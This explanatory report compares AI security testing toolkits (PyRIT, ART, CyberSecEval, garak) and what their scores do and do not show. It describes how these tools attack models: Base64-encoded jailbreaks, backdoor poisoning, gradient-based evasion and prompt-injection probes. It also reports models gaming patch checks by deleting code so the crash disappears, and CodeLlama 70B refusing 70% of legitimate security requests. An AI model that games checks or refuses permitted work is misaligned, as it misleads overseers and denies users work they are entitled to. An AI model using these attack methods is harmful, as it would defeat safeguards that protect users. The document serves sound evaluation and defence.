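Microsoft states that PyRIT's encoding scenario "mimics the Garak encoding probe" and by default uses the same data, which consists of slurs and snippets of web code like those attackers try to insert into other people's pages. PyRIT encodes each item in one of 17 ways, including Morse code and Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. It asks the target to decode the text, then checks whether the answer contains the original. Version 1.0 added more techniques from garak, including one for web injection.

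Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* includes a sample run of the encoding scenario against GPT-4o, made with development version 0.12.1. The run used one term from the slur list and only the Base64 encoding. GPT-4o decoded and repeated the term in 18 of 20 attempts (90%). But the baseline also succeeded in its one attempt, so the run gives no evidence that the encoding helped. The run demonstrates the software but has too little data to measure GPT-4o.

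A pass on this scenario is also ambiguous. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that small models often cannot read encodings such as Base64, and they consider testing such models this way a waste of resources. A small model may therefore pass because it did not understand the request, and a more capable successor with the same safety training could fail.

Bad results on encoded text from both toolkits are not independent findings, because the tests use the same idea and, by default, the same lists. The numbers can still differ because PyRIT takes at most three items from each list by default, and the two tools count attempts and score answers differently.

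### The claim that PyRIT has no attack library

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that PyRIT had no "official curated library of attack patterns" and that users had to develop their own datasets. If this were true, PyRIT would be little use to a team without specialists.

The claim was already wrong as a general statement, because PyRIT's first release, more than two years earlier, included well-known public jailbreaks. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), an April 2026 post on one of Microsoft's Azure blogs, reports that PyRIT has more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies. The scenarios use datasets from Microsoft's own red team and from outside collections such as HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The alliance's report also contradicts itself, since an earlier passage credits PyRIT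 with "pre-built attack pattern libraries".

This may be partly because the report describes an older version of PyRIT. It refers to orchestrators, and its test setup stored results in DuckDB, which is not on Microsoft's current list of storage options. The alliance was also looking for a library arranged by its own 12 categories of threats to agents, such as memory poisoning and goal manipulation. None of the ten scenarios in Microsoft's list is about such a threat. The narrower claim that PyRIT had no ready-made library of attacks on agents would have fitted that list much better. The alliance also found that PyRIT judges an agent by its text and cannot observe which tools the agent actually uses.

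Someone still has to decide which scenarios matter for a given product and add whatever is missing. In a post, vsriramdas says PyRIT supplies "the building blocks, not the pipeline", and wraps it in a custom scanner with rules for blocking a release.

### What automation changed at Microsoft

The most detailed public account of PyRIT's use comes from its developers. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them. They write that the growing number of products, and of risks in each, had made fully manual testing impractical. PyRIT let the team try more techniques on each product and repeat a prompt often enough to estimate how likely a failure was.

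They do not report how many weaknesses were found with and without PyRIT, or compare the hours spent. Their account is good evidence that a busy team found automation necessary, but it cannot show how much PyRIT improved the results or whether another tool would have done as well.

The review gives more detail about the work people still had to do. A language model can usually tell whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. It is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or the science of dangerous weapons, and in several operations the team had to ask experts whether an answer was harmful. The team also needed people who knew the relevant languages and cultures to judge harm in them. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the safety training carried over surprisingly well from English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues caution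 that this may not hold for languages with less training data.

Some of the team's case studies show why a person had to be involved. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people in ordinary situations without stating their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. A program can produce the images, but someone first had to suspect a bias and think of a scene that would reveal it. In another operation, the team combined weaknesses in several parts of an application to reach private user data, and wrote the prompts by hand because each step depended on how the parts fitted together. The team also found a security flaw in a video-processing product that sending more prompts to the model would not have exposed, because the flaw came from an outdated conventional software component.

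The team also talked to chatbots while posing as users in distress, such as someone who was grieving or considering self-harm. When the review appeared, specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine were still helping to write guidelines for these tests. By mid-2026, PyRIT had a psychosocial scenario, which checks whether a model recognises a crisis and encourages the user to seek professional help. People still have to decide what a good answer to a grieving user looks like and write it down as a scoring guide, which PyRIT can then apply to as many conversations as the team's budget allows.

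## What does the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox add?

Unlike garak and PyRIT, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is mainly for models that turn numbers into predictions, such as image classifiers, fraud detectors and speech recognisers. It also includes defences, which the other three toolkits mostly lack.

### The four threats

In an *evasion* attack, a shopper might stick a printed pattern on a bag of expensive mushrooms so that a self-checkout camera identifies them as potatoes. The attack is *targeted* if the shopper needs the answer "potatoes" and *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do.

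*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a street-sign classifier with a hidden flaw called a backdoor. An attacker had added doctored images to its training data, which made the classifier read any stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. It still did well on ordinary signs, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

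In an *extraction* attack, a competitor could send thousands of photographs to a paid plant-identification service, record its answers and train a cheaper model on them.

As an example of *inference*, suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of people with a rare disease. Anyone who can work out that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis. This attack, called membership inference, requires a statistical judgement about one record, whereas chatbot leakage tests usually check answers for private text. ART also has attacks that infer a missing attribute of a person or reconstruct training data.

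Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full access to the model's structure and parameters, while in a *black-box* attack they can only send inputs and see outputs. A black-box attacker can still use many queries to estimate how the model behaves, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target.

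### One interface to many libraries

ART wraps each model in an *estimator*, which gives attacks a common interface to models built with different software libraries, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Each library has its own commands, so without this interface a researcher would have to rewrite every attack for every library. The estimator plays much the same role as a generator in garak.

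According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators*, every estimator has the same basic methods for prediction and training. Some can also calculate gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each input number changed slightly. Many white-box attacks need these gradients. The user gives an attack an estimator and a set of inputs, and the attack returns altered inputs of the same shape. The same code can attack both PyTorch and TensorFlow networks.

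Users can also attach defences to the estimator, such as one that compresses each image before the model sees it. Nicolae and colleagues explain that ART then calculates gradients through the defence, or approximates them where it can't calculate them exactly. Otherwise, a defence might appear to work only because it hid the gradients from the attack.

### How an evasion attack works

The textbook form of evasion is an optimisation problem. Given an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change d that solves:

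maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every coordinate i

L is the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's prediction is. The limit e keeps each input number close to its original value, so that an altered photograph still looks normal to a person.

A model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. It has weights (2, −1), and it labels an input "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if the score is negative. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the score is:

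2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2

The model correctly answers "cat". The attacker may change each number by at most 0.1 and wants the score to fall. The first weight is positive, so the attacker lowers the first number to 0.2. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second number to 0.5. The new score is:

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1

The score has fallen by 0.3, and the label has changed to "dog". No change within the limit could lower the score further, because the largest possible fall is e times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3.

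The same sum explains why images are so vulnerable. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear model gave each of them a weight of only 0.01 in size, changing every number by 3% of its range could move the score by about 0.92, because the small changes would all push it in the same direction.

A neural network is not linear, so the attacker uses its gradient in place of the weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method moves every input number by e in whichever direction raises the loss. It is fast because it calculates the gradient only once, but the gradient may change along the way. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient at each one, and pulls the result back whenever it goes beyond the limit.

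### How ART measures robustness

The simplest measure is *accuracy under attack*, the share of inputs the model still labels correctly after the attack alters them. The figure means little without the name of the attack and the limit e. In the toy example, accuracy under attack is 0% at a limit of 0.1 and 100% at 0.05.

*Empirical robustness* measures how large a change the attack needed. For every successful attack, ART divides the size of the change by the size of the original input, then averages the results. In the toy example, the shortest change that reaches the boundary between cat and dog is 0.2 ÷ √5, or about 0.09, long. The input is 0.5 long, so the ratio is about 18%. An inefficient attack would make a larger change and produce a higher figure, making the same model look more robust.

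The average also leaves out failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds against model A on 10 of 100 inputs, changing those inputs by 5% on average, and against model B on 90 of 100, changing them by 8% on average. Model B gets the better empirical robustness score even though the attack succeeds against it nine times as often, so a report should also give the success rate.

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a distance within which no change to the input can flip the label, and it does not depend on any particular attack. It divides the gap between the model's score for its chosen class and its score for another class by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink near the input. If the toy model's score of 0.2 is the gap, and a change of e per coordinate can shrink it by 3e, the result is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.067, so changing each coordinate by less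 than that cannot flip the label.

That answer is exact because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. For a neural network, ART samples random points near the input, records the steepest slopes and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the maximum slope. If that estimate is too low, the CLEVER score will be too high, so the score is not a guarantee.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module also includes two privacy measures, which score how much a model may reveal about each training record. One, pointwise differential training privacy, compares models trained with and without that record. A developer could use these scores to find the people whose data is most exposed.

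### Defences

AppSec Santa counted more than 30 defences in ART in March 2026. Some clean up an input before it reaches the model, for example by smoothing or compressing an image. Some try to detect altered inputs, and others change how the model is trained. ART also includes certified methods such as randomised smoothing, which can establish that no change below a certain size will alter a prediction.

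*Adversarial training* adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. A notebook from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox project shows the method's benefits and drawbacks on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. It attacks 100 test images with PGD, which can change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
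|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Ordinary | 98% | 1% |
| ViT | Adversarial | 88% | 43% |
| Swin | Ordinary | 92% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 89% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70% | 47% |

The attack almost completely defeated all three models when they had only ordinary training. Adversarial training helped a lot, but it lowered accuracy on normal images by 19 points for ResNet-50 and 10 for ViT. Training ViT this way also took an estimated 15 hours on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. With only 100 images, the gap between 43% and 47% is too small to rank the two defended models.

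The defended models had also been trained against the same type of attack, with the same limit on the size of the changes, so the results do not show how well they would resist larger changes or a different method. A printed sticker, for instance, changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel a little.

ART has filters that search training data for poisoned examples. One of them, activation clustering, assumes that a backdoored model reaches the same label in two different ways. For example, the model labels a real speed-limit sign by its features, but gives a doctored stop sign the same label partly because of the sticker on it. The filter takes the model's internal values for all the training examples with one label and divides them into two groups. Nicolae and colleagues show the groups separating clearly in a poisoned model that classified film reviews. The method always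 produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so an analyst or a further test has to decide whether one of them is poison.

### Why ART fits chatbots badly

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation describes a black-box classifier that can wrap a model available only through an online service. The user specifies the input shape and number of classes in advance, and supplies a function that takes an array of numbers and returns a class for each input.

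A chatbot meets none of these requirements. Its input is text of any length, and you can't add 0.1 to the word "parrot". A language model converts words into numbers internally, and someone with its weights can calculate gradients for those numbers, but a slightly altered set of numbers may not correspond to any word. A customer of a hosted chatbot usually can't see the numbers or the gradients.

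Chatbots pose a separate problem for ART because many prompts have no single correct answer. ART can attack speech recognisers, which also output text, but a recording has a correct transcript, so software can measure how far an attack has moved the model's output away from it. A request for a poem about trains has thousands of acceptable answers. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer broke a rule requires a judge like those in garak and PyRIT, and ART's standard metrics do not include one.

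The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offers little for language models. In June 2026, its index listed images, tables, audio and video as examples of supported data. ART's estimators covered tasks such as classification, object detection and speech recognition, with no category for chat models. Version 1.16.0 added an estimator for models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.16.0*, but the accompanying notebook describes support for image models and calls it "a developing feature".

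ART's support for multimodal models, which combine text with images or other data, is less clear. When IBM announced the Hugging Face integration, IBM manager Nathalie Baracaldo Angel told VentureBeat that ART would soon support CLIP, a model that links images and text. In May 2026, ART's *art.experimental.estimators* page described only an estimator for JAX, a machine-learning library, though the code may include CLIP support that the page doesn't cover.

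### Maintenance

ART's development had slowed sharply by 2026. Version 1.20.0 added a robustness score and support for newer object-detection models, and removed support for two older frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. The release added nothing for language models. Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest release in June 2026.

beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026), from a site that tracks open-source projects, answered no in May 2026 and dated the last change to the code to 13 November 2025. People still use the library, however. In June 2026, the Python package index recorded 27,716 downloads of IBM's toolkit over 30 days, though this includes automated downloads by testing systems. IBM has also built an extension called HEART, which packages a selection of ART's methods for testing models for the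 US Department of Defense, according to PyPI's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*.

Slow development matters less for established mathematical attacks than for jailbreaks, which date quickly. PGD, for example, works the same way as it did in 2018. ART's security flaws are a more urgent problem than its pace. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that could let an attacker take over the computer running an ART evaluation. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists this flaw and two related ones, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

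All three flaws are in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. They affect versions up to 1.20.1, which was still the latest release in June 2026, so no release had fixed them by then. A team that calls ART's attacks directly from Python does not need the Kubeflow component. Anyone who uses it should first check for a fixed version and not let untrusted people supply its settings or model files.

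### What a chatbot team would gain

A team that tests only a hosted chatbot would gain almost nothing from ART, because the team can't retrain the model, inspect the training data or calculate gradients. Garak or PyRIT would test the conversation far more directly.

ART adds more if the product contains other models that the team controls. A shopping assistant might use an image classifier to recognise products in customers' photographs, and a bank's chatbot might pass transactions to a fraud detector. ART can test whether small changes to a photograph or a transaction fool those models, and the team can retrain any that are fooled. An attacker who wants a fraudulent payment approved has more reason to target the fraud detector than the chatbot.

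## What does CyberSecEval measure?

CyberSecEval measures whether a model writes insecure code, whether it helps with cyberattacks and how well it does defensive security work. A model can do well in one area and badly in another. For example, it might refuse every request for help with an attack and still write a login page that anyone can bypass.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* describes CyberSecEval as the longest-running set of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. Each new version, up to version 4, added tests to the earlier ones. The results in this table are out of date because newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

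| Version | Date | Main additions | A main result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Insecure code, help with cyberattacks | Seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models wrote insecure code in 30% of tests and complied with 52% of attack requests |
| 2 | April 2024 | Prompt injection, misuse of code interpreters, exploiting flaws, false refusals | Average compliance with attack requests was 28% for a newer group that included Llama 3, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro |
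| 3 | July 2024 | Phishing, help for human hackers, autonomous attacks | Llama 3 405B gave 62 volunteers no statistically significant advantage |
| 4 | 2025 | AutoPatchBench, CyberSOCEval | Models correctly repaired 5–11% of bugs and answered 15–28% of malware questions |

### The insecure-code test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, built this test around the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. Its 189 rules cover 50 types of weakness from a public list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. A rule might flag strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. Some rules search for text patterns and others for structures in the code. The detector can also handle fragments that would not compile,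 which is useful because models often return only part of a program.

To create the test cases, the researchers ran the detector on a large collection of open-source code and used the insecure lines it found in two ways:

- In the *autocomplete* variant, the model sees the ten lines before the insecure one and has to continue the code.
- In the *instruct* variant, a language model turns the insecure line and its surroundings into a written request, such as "write a function that reads a spreadsheet file". The model under test then writes the code from that request.

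The score is the pass rate, which is the share of answers in which the detector finds nothing. In the version that Inspect Evals adapted, each variant has 1,916 cases.

Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand to test the detector's accuracy. Its precision was 96% and its recall 79%, so it rarely raised false alarms but missed about a fifth of the insecure answers. This makes models look safer than they are. If the detector flags 300 of 1,000 answers, about 288 of those are insecure, which is 79% of a true total of about 365. The reported rate would be 30% and the true rate about 36%, provided the detector is as accurate on a new model's code as it was on the answers from 2023.

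In the 2023 results, better coding models wrote more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that a model that learns patterns well also learns bad habits from its training data. However, they measured coding ability by how closely an answer matched the original code, which they had chosen because it contained an insecure line. A model that copied the original exactly would get the top score for coding ability and fail the security test, so the method probably produced some of the correlation.

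The test still gives similar results for much newer models. The 2024 figures below come from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft AI (2026) ran the tests on its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft reported pass rates, which the table converts to the share of answers flagged as insecure.

| Model | Year of test | Flagged, instruct | Flagged, autocomplete |
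|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 35% | 30% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 39% | 31% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 37% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 38% | 44% |

The two teams may have used different settings, so small differences mean little, but the results show no improvement comparable to the large gains models have made in writing code that works. One possible reason is that each case gives the model ten lines that originally led up to an insecure call, which encourages it to make the same call. The test therefore measures how often a model repeats a known insecure practice in such a context, and the rate in ordinary programming could be much lower.

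### What static rules miss

A static rule matches a pattern in code, but the same pattern can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another. A simple rule would flag a call to strcpy even if the program checks the length of the text first, which may make the call safe. The rule might also miss code that copies the text one character at a time without checking its length, which has the same flaw as an unchecked strcpy call.

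*SeCodePLT* (2024), a rival benchmark for code security, lists CyberSecEval as relying on static rules and a language model's judgment, and marks its data as unverified. SeCodePLT combines static checks with dynamic tests, which run the code and can show whether a suspected flaw causes harm.

Meta's researchers had already acknowledged in 2023 that static analysis produces false positives and negatives. They designed the detector to find risky practices, not to prove that a program was vulnerable, and argued that it was accurate enough to show a model's overall tendency across hundreds of tests. In version 3, Wan and colleagues added that the test covers obviously insecure code but not subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. Static rules can also check code fragments, which make up many autocomplete answers, whereas a dynamic test needs a program that runs.

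The criticism matters most when people use a high pass rate as evidence that code is safe to release. The rules cannot show that, but they can be used to compare how often two models make the same known mistakes.

Meta also uses the detector in Code Shield, a filter that blocks insecure code before it reaches the user. A model whose output passes through Code Shield should do very well on this benchmark, since the same rules filter and grade its code. A fair test of Code Shield would need a different detector.

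### Help with cyberattacks, and false refusals

The attack-compliance test has 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods for attacking computer systems, whereas MITRE ATLAS covers attacks on AI. The categories cover stages of an attack, from researching a target to stealing its data.

Security professionals wrote sentence fragments of three kinds: an opening that might give the speaker's job, the type of answer wanted, and an attack technique. A program combined the fragments into requests, and a Llama model rewrote them to add variety. The original scoring process had four steps:

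1. The model under test answers each request three times.
2. A pattern matcher looks for refusals and counts them as harmless.
3. A language model explains how each remaining answer could contribute to an attack.
4. Another language model reads the answer and the explanation, then decides whether the answer is malicious.

An answer counts against the model only if it would significantly help with the request. This is a sensible definition of harm, but a model can do well because it is incapable, as with PyRIT's encoding tests. In the small April 2026 run by Inspect Evals, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.4 mini refused any of 23 requests. The judge called eight of GPT-5.4's answers malicious and only one of GPT-5.4 mini's, so the gap came from how the judge assessed their answers.

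In 2023, the researchers compared the scoring process with their own reading of 465 answers and found 94% precision and 84% recall. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that they did not publish a measure of agreement between human raters. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the remaining error comes from the scoring process and how much from disagreement about what counts as help.

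Models complied most often with ambiguous requests, such as finding the machines on a network, which network administrators also do. They complied least with requests to hide an intrusion or run an attacker's code. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that many of the test requests could be either safe or unsafe. A compliance rate of zero is therefore not obviously the right goal, since a model could reach it by refusing to discuss security at all.

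Version 2 introduced the *false refusal rate* to detect this:

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent

The requests concern legitimate security work but may sound suspicious. Inspect's version has 750 of them. Several models in the 2024 test refused fewer than 15%. The 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama had looked much safer than the smaller CodeLlama models on the attack requests, but it refused 70% of the legitimate ones, which would have made it nearly useless to a security team.

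Average compliance with attack requests fell from 52% in version 1 to 28% in version 2. Bhatt and colleagues saw this as a sign that the industry was taking the problem more seriously, but the two averages cover different sets of models, which may explain part of the fall.

A filter involves the same trade-off. When Wan and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, on both the input and the output of Llama 3 405B, violations fell by about half, but the false refusal rate rose from almost nothing to 10%. When they filtered only the output, the rate rose to just 2%.

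### Tests of attacking skill

Versions 2 and 3 also test a model's skill at attacking, separately from its willingness to help. In the *exploitation* tests, the model receives small programs, each with a planted flaw, and must find an input that triggers it. A generator creates most of the programs at random, so the model cannot have memorised them, and supplies a working solution to prove that each one is solvable.

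In 2024, most models did not fully solve these tests, though those with stronger coding skills did better. The models worked without the tools a human would use. Google's Naptime project gave models such tools and improved their results on the version 2 tests by up to 20 times, according to Wan and colleagues. A low score without tools is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Version 2 also has 500 requests to misuse a *code interpreter*, a tool that lets a model run the code it writes. The models complied with 13% to 47% of them. A judge reads the code instead of running it. This is safer and uses fewer resources, but it cannot show whether the attack would have worked. Version 2 also introduced prompt-injection tests.

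To test phishing, version 3 has the tested model converse with another model that simulates the victim. Human graders rated persuasiveness on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The automated judge's scores correlated strongly with theirs (r = 0.89), but there were only four graders, and they read ten conversations per model. More fundamentally, a simulated victim may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

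Version 3 included a study of 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then an hour on a different exercise with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more stages and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The model may still have been useful to attackers, because results varied so much between participants that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone also used the model in the second hour, when they had already practised but may have been tired or short of time. Giving half the participants the model in the first hour instead would have separated its effect from those of practice, tiredness and time pressure.

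To test autonomous attacks, Wan and colleagues connected Llama 3 to one virtual machine and told it to attack another. Over 85 runs, the model was good at finding open services, but every attempt to exploit them failed. The test used simple prompting, and an attacker who put in more effort might have got further with the same model.

Inspect Evals leaves out its version of this test, called autonomous uplift, because it only simulated the results of commands. The simulation could give credit for a realistic-looking command that would have failed on an actual computer, or fail a clever command that it did not account for. The prototype remains in the code for developers.

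### AutoPatchBench: repairing vulnerable programs

Meta released AutoPatchBench in April 2025 to measure how well AI systems repair security flaws. It contains 136 bugs in real C and C++ programs, all found by fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs to make it crash. The bugs come from ARVO, a public collection of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities. Meta kept only those with a crash it could reproduce reliably, a usable record of where the crash happened and a developer's fix that passed further fuzzing. A simpler subset, AutoPatchBench-Lite, has 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function.

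A patch that stops the crash is not necessarily correct. If a photo editor crashes on very wide pictures, a model could "fix" it by deleting the code that opens pictures. AutoPatchBench therefore checks a patch in several ways:

1. The patched program must build.
2. The input that caused the original crash must no longer do so.
3. The program must survive more fuzzing, which lasted ten minutes in Meta's first study.
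4. The program must behave like the developer's fixed version when both receive the same inputs.

The last check, *white-box differential testing*, uses a script to compare the internal values of the two programs, such as a function's variables and return value. The script runs each input three times to identify values that change at random, then ignores them. In some cases the script can't make the comparison. If both programs time out, for example, the patch passes by default.

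In Meta's first study, models produced patches that stopped the crash for about 60% of the Lite bugs, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. The results for Llama 4 Maverick, whose patches security experts also reviewed, show where the others failed:

| Stage | Patches remaining | Share of the 113 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Built and stopped the crash | 73 | 65% |
| Passed ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 39% |
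| Passed differential testing | 12 | 11% |
| Accepted by human experts | 5 | 4% |

Differential testing rejected 32 patches, and the experts agreed with every rejection. But the experts also rejected seven of the 12 patches that passed, so the published success rate of 11% was more than twice the rate they would have given. The automatic check is therefore useful for discarding bad patches, but passing it is not enough reason to install a patch.

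Meta also reported that models sometimes "cheated" by removing or changing code so that the crash disappeared but its cause remained. This happened more often when the model had to retry within the same conversation. The verification step caught most of these patches.

The patching test that Inspect Evals left out lacked these checks. It did not give the model the source code, and it had no way to build and test a patch. The formatting bug in the port's scoring code also affected patching more visibly than any other task.

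Automated patching has improved a great deal since Meta's study, although the newer evidence comes from other benchmarks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that in early 2026 the best combinations of model and software correctly repaired about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities (71%), and the weakest repaired about 36. These figures are not directly comparable with Meta's, which came from a basic patch generator that could change only one function, but they suggest that Meta's 5% to 11% probably underestimates what current systems can do.

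Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), an article about a benchmark released that September, reports that checking only whether a known crash disappears inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average, and that agents often reproduced the developers' original patches from memory. AutoPatchBench could also have this memory problem, because its bugs and their fixes were public before Meta assembled the benchmark.

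Scores also depend on how the test is set up. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists internet access, time limits, the description of the bug and the definition of success among the factors that can distort results. For example, an agent with internet access might look up the official fix.

### CyberSOCEval: analysing malware and threat reports

CyberSOCEval tests work done in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, built it as part of version 4. It has two sets of multiple-choice questions:

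- *Malware analysis* has 609 questions about logs of what malicious programs did when researchers ran them in an isolated Windows environment.
- *Threat intelligence* has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods.

A question can have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Suppose the correct options are A, C and D, and a model chooses A and C. It scores zero, the same as a model that gets everything wrong. The suite therefore also reports *Jaccard similarity*:

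Jaccard similarity = correct options chosen ÷ all options that are correct or chosen

For this answer it is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If the model had chosen all four of A, B, C and D, it would be 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

The first models tested scored about 15% to 28% on malware analysis and 43% to 53% on threat intelligence. Random guessing would score about 0.6% and 1.7%, so even the lower results show considerable skill. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on threat reports when given the text instead of images of the pages. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lacked the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suggested these models might need more training on security problems.

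The results from 2026 are mostly close to the original ranges:

| Source and date | Model | Malware analysis | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 21% (3 of 14) | 54% (7 of 13) |
| Inspect Evals, April 2026 | GPT-5 mini | 29% (4 of 14) | 69% (9 of 13) |
| Inspect Evals, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% (3 of 14) | 54% (7 of 13) |
| *CT0*, October 2026 | Base Qwen model | 20% (97 of 478) | Not reported |

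The Inspect samples are too small to rank the models. On malware analysis, GPT-5 mini's score differs from the other two by one question, and the exact 95% confidence interval for three correct answers out of 14 is about 5% to 51%. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports a result with a much narrower interval, 16.6% to 24.3%. But that result covers only one base model, and none of the models in the table is among the strongest available in late 2026. It is uncertain whether the best current models score above the 2025 range.

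A model can also have a low exact-match score and still partly understand the questions. GPT-5.4 got only 21% of the malware questions completely right, but its average Jaccard similarity was 62%. Partly correct answers might be useful to an analyst who checks them, but an automated system that acts on them could miss part of an attack.

Small models face an additional obstacle because a full malware log can take up to 128,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skipped the malware questions because its models were trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens. On threat intelligence, a general model with four billion parameters scored 6% and a version trained for security scored 19%. Part of this gain may come from learning to answer in the right format, since the general model's Jaccard similarity was 10%, below the average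 of about 17% from choosing one of six options at random.

Deason and colleagues identify several other limits. Llama models wrote most of the questions, which could favour other Llama models, although experts reviewed and edited every question. The malware logs come only from Windows. Multiple-choice questions are easier than an analyst's real work because they supply the possible conclusions, whereas an analyst has to decide what to look for and when to act.

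### The state of the suite in late 2026

Meta describes version 4 as the latest in its documentation. The list of eight test types there includes AutoPatchBench but not CyberSOCEval, so anyone relying on it could miss half of what version 4 added. Deason and colleagues last revised the CyberSOCEval paper in November 2025. The maintainers of the Inspect port were still fixing its scoring in April 2026, and researchers were using the malware questions in October 2026.

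Few public results cover the whole suite. In June 2026, the benchmark site LLM Stats listed only one model for CyberSecEval 4, MAI-Thinking-1, with a score of 63%. That score matches the insecure-code results that Microsoft AI published, so it does not measure how well the model refuses attack requests, repairs software or analyses malware.

Cost is only a modest obstacle to fuller testing. Inspect Evals estimated that one complete run of its eight tasks would cost about $29 for GPT-5 mini, $193 for GPT-5.4 and $213 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those tasks don't include AutoPatchBench, which also requires a team to build and fuzz each patched program.

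## How well are prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and hallucination covered?

Garak 0.18.0 has ready-made tests for all four risks. PyRIT is strong on jailbreaks and has one scenario for data leakage, CyberSecEval 4 tests direct prompt injection, and ART has privacy attacks on conventional models. But many of the tests measure something narrower than the risk they are named after, so a list of modules overstates the coverage.

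### Direct prompt injection

Garak's promptinject module is based on PromptInject, a research framework from 2022. Each probe gives the target a harmless task, such as extracting keywords from a text, and adds an instruction to print a set phrase instead. The three phrases listed in Garak's documentation are two short violent slogans and one long sentence. The detector checks the answer for the phrase, regardless of capitalization. The full set of prompts takes thousands of requests, so a default scan uses a selection.

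Printing the phrase does little harm in itself. Testers use it as a proxy because software can recognise it easily, and because a model that drops its task to print a chosen sentence might also drop its task to do something worse. The proxy can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the task is to summarise an article about tulips and the planted word is "marmalade". If the model writes "I will ignore the request to print marmalade" and then summarises the article, it has resisted the attack, but the detector records a hit. If the model abandons the summary and prints the word in French, the attack has succeeded, but the detector misses it.

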